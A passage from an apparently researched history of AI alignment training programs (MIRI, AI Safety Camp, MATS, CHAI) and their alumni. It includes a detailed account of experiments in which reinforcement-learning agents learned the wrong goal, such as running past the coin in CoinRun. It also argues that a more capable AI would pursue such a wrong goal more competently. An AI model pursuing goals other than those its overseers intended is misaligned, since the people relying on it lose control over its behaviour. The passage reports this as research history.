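Hubinger said the paper led to a chance to work with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI. MIRI's program had helped start his career, and he joined MIRI as a researcher in November 2019, though he described his views as quite different from those of many colleagues. They thought systems built with current methods were unlikely to ever be safe and wanted to find another way to build AI. Hubinger agreed that inner alignment was the main obstacle but thought researchers might solve it for such systems.

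### Objective robustness

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that kept its skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

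Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the agent could not tell which one the researchers wanted. The team then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in 2 to 11 percent of levels. Agents ignored the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place.

In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce went out of its way to collect all of them when they became plentiful, even though half were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal, though they were only a means to the reward.

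According to a later version of the paper, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently proposed demonstrating the problem, while Lee Sharkey suggested the set of games and thought of the CoinRun test. The camp's official team consisted of Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Langosco as an outside collaborator. Sharkey was on another team, which was trying to visualize how agents trained on CoinRun made decisions. The idea for the project's best-known experiment thus came from someone who might never have heard about the project if the camp had kept its teams apart.

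Hubinger and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah also guided the participants throughout the project. The participants' main inspiration was the work on learned optimization. One of their maze experiments came from a post by Hubinger, and the game with keys and chests came from a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett. Koch and colleagues trace public discussion of the underlying worry to pieces by Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2016. Nobody assigned the project, so "participant-generated" is still a fair description, but the participants did not have to discover the problem or work out alone why it mattered.

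The first version appeared in May 2021, but the paper took more than another year to get into ICML, a major machine learning conference. David Krueger joined after the first version, helped write the new one, and proposed a formal definition of when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The definition compares two explanations of an agent's behavior. One treats the agent as pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a device that reacts to its surroundings without one. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in a new setting but the goal-based explanation fits its behavior better. In a simple test, one agent reliably went to where its target used to be, and the method gave a probability above 99.9 percent that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck, the probability was 7 percent.

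Sharkey and Langosco also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which had one part for choosing actions and another for estimating future reward. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so correcting the estimates alone might not have corrected the behavior.

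Shah suggested the name "goal misgeneralization," which replaced "objective robustness failure" and caught on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the concept to explain why improving an AI's planning could make matters worse, since the AI would pursue the wrong goal more competently. The paper's first author, Richard Ngo, who was a MATS mentor that winter, was building on work by camp participants. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) also used their definition in an attempt to prevent the problem.

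Koch and colleagues thank the camp's organizers for bringing them together, which is more useful evidence than general praise because it shows what the camp did. Koch, who says he co-led the project, later held a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he continued to study what it means for an AI to have a goal.

### Smaller projects

John Wentworth wrote four of the 32 posts on Pace's list for the 2019 writing day, more than anyone else. One was about logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by treating them as prices in a market. Wentworth argued that any method meeting the same standard could be described as a market. He started from MIRI's work but came up with both the question and the answer himself. He published the post in one day without a supervisor, though he may have been thinking about it for months, since the organizers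 had asked for ideas that attendees already had.

Three years later, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall studied modularity, the tendency of brains and some neural networks to divide into fairly separate parts, at the sixth AI Safety Camp. They wanted to know when a process such as evolution or training would produce modular systems. All the projects at that camp started from a mentor's problem, and this one almost certainly came from Wentworth. The team's first post was about "selection theorems," his term for results about what kinds of systems such processes tend to produce.

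The team reviewed theories of modularity from biology, tried to define the concept, and published a list of ten experiments for others to run. The project continued for years after the camp and won further grants. A group at the fifth camp had also studied modularity, after choosing the topic itself, but ran out of time before it could combine its results. Two teams are too few to judge what difference mentors made, and the later one had grants to continue its work. The overlap does show that a mentor could propose a problem participants had already thought of.

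Beth Barnes mentored another team at the sixth camp, on a project called "Pipeline for Measuring Misalignment." Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe wrote a survey paper about which ways of settling moral disagreements people would accept, as a possible guide to what AI should aim for. A workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted it. The paper's topic seems some distance from the project's title, which suggests that the team or Barnes changed direction. Hobbhahn went on to help found Apollo Research, where Bushnaq later worked.

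At MATS, the earliest writing followed the mentors' questions most closely. In the 2021 trial, every participant rewrote a piece that Hubinger had selected. Several later posts link to *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement of the winter 2022 round. One of them, published on November 12, five days after training began, explained a proposal by the mentor Vanessa Kosoy. Under this proposal, an AI would work out which agents had existed before it, identify the people it should serve, infer what they wanted and help them get it. A short critique of the proposal followed the next day.

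Another post, on November 22, offered "a non-standard shot" at the problem of making an AI that reliably produces as many diamonds as possible, an old puzzle from MIRI's circle. These posts were probably exercises from the first weeks of training, so they are weak evidence of what scholars did later in their two months in Berkeley. But the quick critique suggests that learning a mentor's proposal did not stop people from questioning it.

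### Where the winter 2022 mentors came from

Ten of the 17 mentors MATS announced for winter 2022 had a documented connection to MIRI's programs or CHAI's internships. The table gives each person's earliest connection.

| Mentor | Earliest connection | Position there |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | MIRI workshop, April 2013 | Guest from Berkeley |
| Stuart Armstrong | MIRI workshop, November 2013 | Guest from Oxford |
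| Nate Soares | MIRI workshop, December 2013 | Guest from Google |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI workshop, May 2015 | Guest from a company |
| Victoria Krakovna | MIRI workshop, June 2015 | Guest from Harvard |
| Owain Evans | MIRI workshop, August 2015 | Guest from MIT |
| Beth Barnes | CHAI internship, 2017 or 2018 | Intern |
| Alex Turner | CHAI internship, 2018 | Intern |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI internship and fellowship, 2018 | Intern and fellow |
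| John Wentworth | MIRI fellowship, 2019 | Fellow |

The details of the list fit poorly with the simple story that early programs let newcomers explore and that these newcomers became the mentors later programs needed. Six of the ten attended research workshops where MIRI chose the subject, and most of those workshops lasted about a week or less. Only Hubinger and Wentworth attended the fellowship. None of the 17 seems to have been a participant at AI Safety Camp, the format that gave newcomers the most freedom, although several had advised or mentored its teams.

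Turner and Barnes are better evidence for a third format, the CHAI internship. According to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), each intern spent a semester on their own research project, mentored by a doctoral student from the start of the project to publication. Barnes then took a job at DeepMind. If these internships helped Turner and Barnes become mentors, they did so by combining a newcomer's own project with steady supervision. Neither MIRI's fellowship nor the first camps combined the two, and MATS offered the combination only to exceptional applicants.

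Turner's documented link to MIRI is much weaker. CHAI (2018) lists him, Hubinger, and Linsefors at a weekend workshop for CHAI and MIRI interns that July. There is no sign that the workshop changed what any of the three worked on.

Some of the six workshop guests were not really newcomers. Armstrong was already working on the risks of AI at Oxford when he came in 2013. The workshop mattered more for Soares, who was a Google engineer at the time, joined MIRI soon afterward and was running it by 2015. Of the six, he is probably the strongest case for crediting an early program, which for him was a week of work on MIRI's own problems.

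The other seven winter mentors were Dan Hendrycks, Jesse Clifton, Neel Nanda, Quintin Pope, Rebecca Gorman, Ngo and Vivek Hebbar. None of them appears on MIRI's workshop lists, among the CHAI interns of 2017 and 2018, or under their own name on the writing-day lists. Some may have attended other events or written under a pseudonym. But people could clearly become mentors by 2022 without having been prominent in the earlier programs.

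MATS also relied less on MIRI's former fellows as it grew. Its only mentor in 2021, Hubinger, was a former fellow, as were two of the six mentors named for the summer of 2022 and two of the 17 that winter. The MIRI fellowship may have mattered a good deal to the start of MATS and much less to its expansion.

### Famous alumni as evidence

A program appears far more powerful when judged by the share of successful people who attended it than by the share of attendees who succeeded. MIRI's lists for 2013 to 2018 name about 100 people, eight of whom were mentors in the winter of 2022. Those eight were almost half of the mentors but only about 8 percent of the attendees. The writing days give a similar result. About 45 people posted in the two years, counting each account as one person, and two of them were MATS mentors by the end of 2022.

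The low percentages don't show that the programs failed, because many attendees did valuable research without mentoring anyone. Some, like the mathematical physicist John Baez, who came to a 2013 workshop, had established careers in other fields that they never intended to leave. But anyone who cites Hubinger as proof of what the fellowship could do should also count the fellows who are no longer well known.

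The overlap between attendees and mentors would be large even if the programs had no effect. Few people worked on alignment before 2019, and MIRI held about 25 workshops in six years, so anyone in the San Francisco area with a serious interest had a good chance of attending one. An attendee who would have become a leading researcher anyway would then look like one of MIRI's successes.

The choice of mentors adds another bias. Kidd, a former scholar of Hubinger's, mostly chose the summer 2022 mentors from people whose work he had read or whom he knew from Berkeley, where MIRI and CHAI also had their offices. Former MIRI and CHAI interns and fellows may have become mentors partly because Kidd was more likely to know them or read their work. The list of mentors is therefore not an independent measure of who had become a good researcher.

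Many people also went through more than one program. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the learned optimization paper, had been at the first AI Safety Camp three months before MIRI's 2018 fellowship. At the camp, he, Linsefors and two others started a project on how learning agents behave when their surroundings can predict their choices. The resulting paper did not appear at NeurIPS until 2021. At least three people who posted on the 2019 writing day had been on teams at the third camp. CFAR held that year's fellowship from August 9 to 24, in the middle of Hubinger's internship at OpenAI, so his writing day post may owe as much to Christiano as to MIRI.

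Specific changes during the program are better evidence of its influence than a participant's later fame. Hubinger arrived at MIRI as a programmer working on type theory, heard about a different problem at the fellowship, and spent much of the next several years on it. He might well have become an alignment researcher without the fellowship, since he was already running an effective altruism club at his college and had met MIRI's staff. There is much stronger evidence that the program changed his research subject than that it gave him his career.

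The test gives a less clear answer for Wentworth. He published four technical posts in one day, so he probably had most of the ideas before the fellowship. The fellowship may have helped him finish them or find readers, but neither the posts nor his later work as a mentor shows that it made him a researcher.

Hubinger also worked under a supervisor and mentored others between his summer as a fellow and his first autumn as a MATS mentor. In the summer of 2019 he worked under Christiano on theoretical questions, and two of the pieces he wrote then dealt with inner alignment, the subject he had taken up at the fellowship. One of them answered a question that Christiano had left open. After MIRI hired him, he mentored three people individually, according to his résumé. One was Adam Shimi, who later started Refine.
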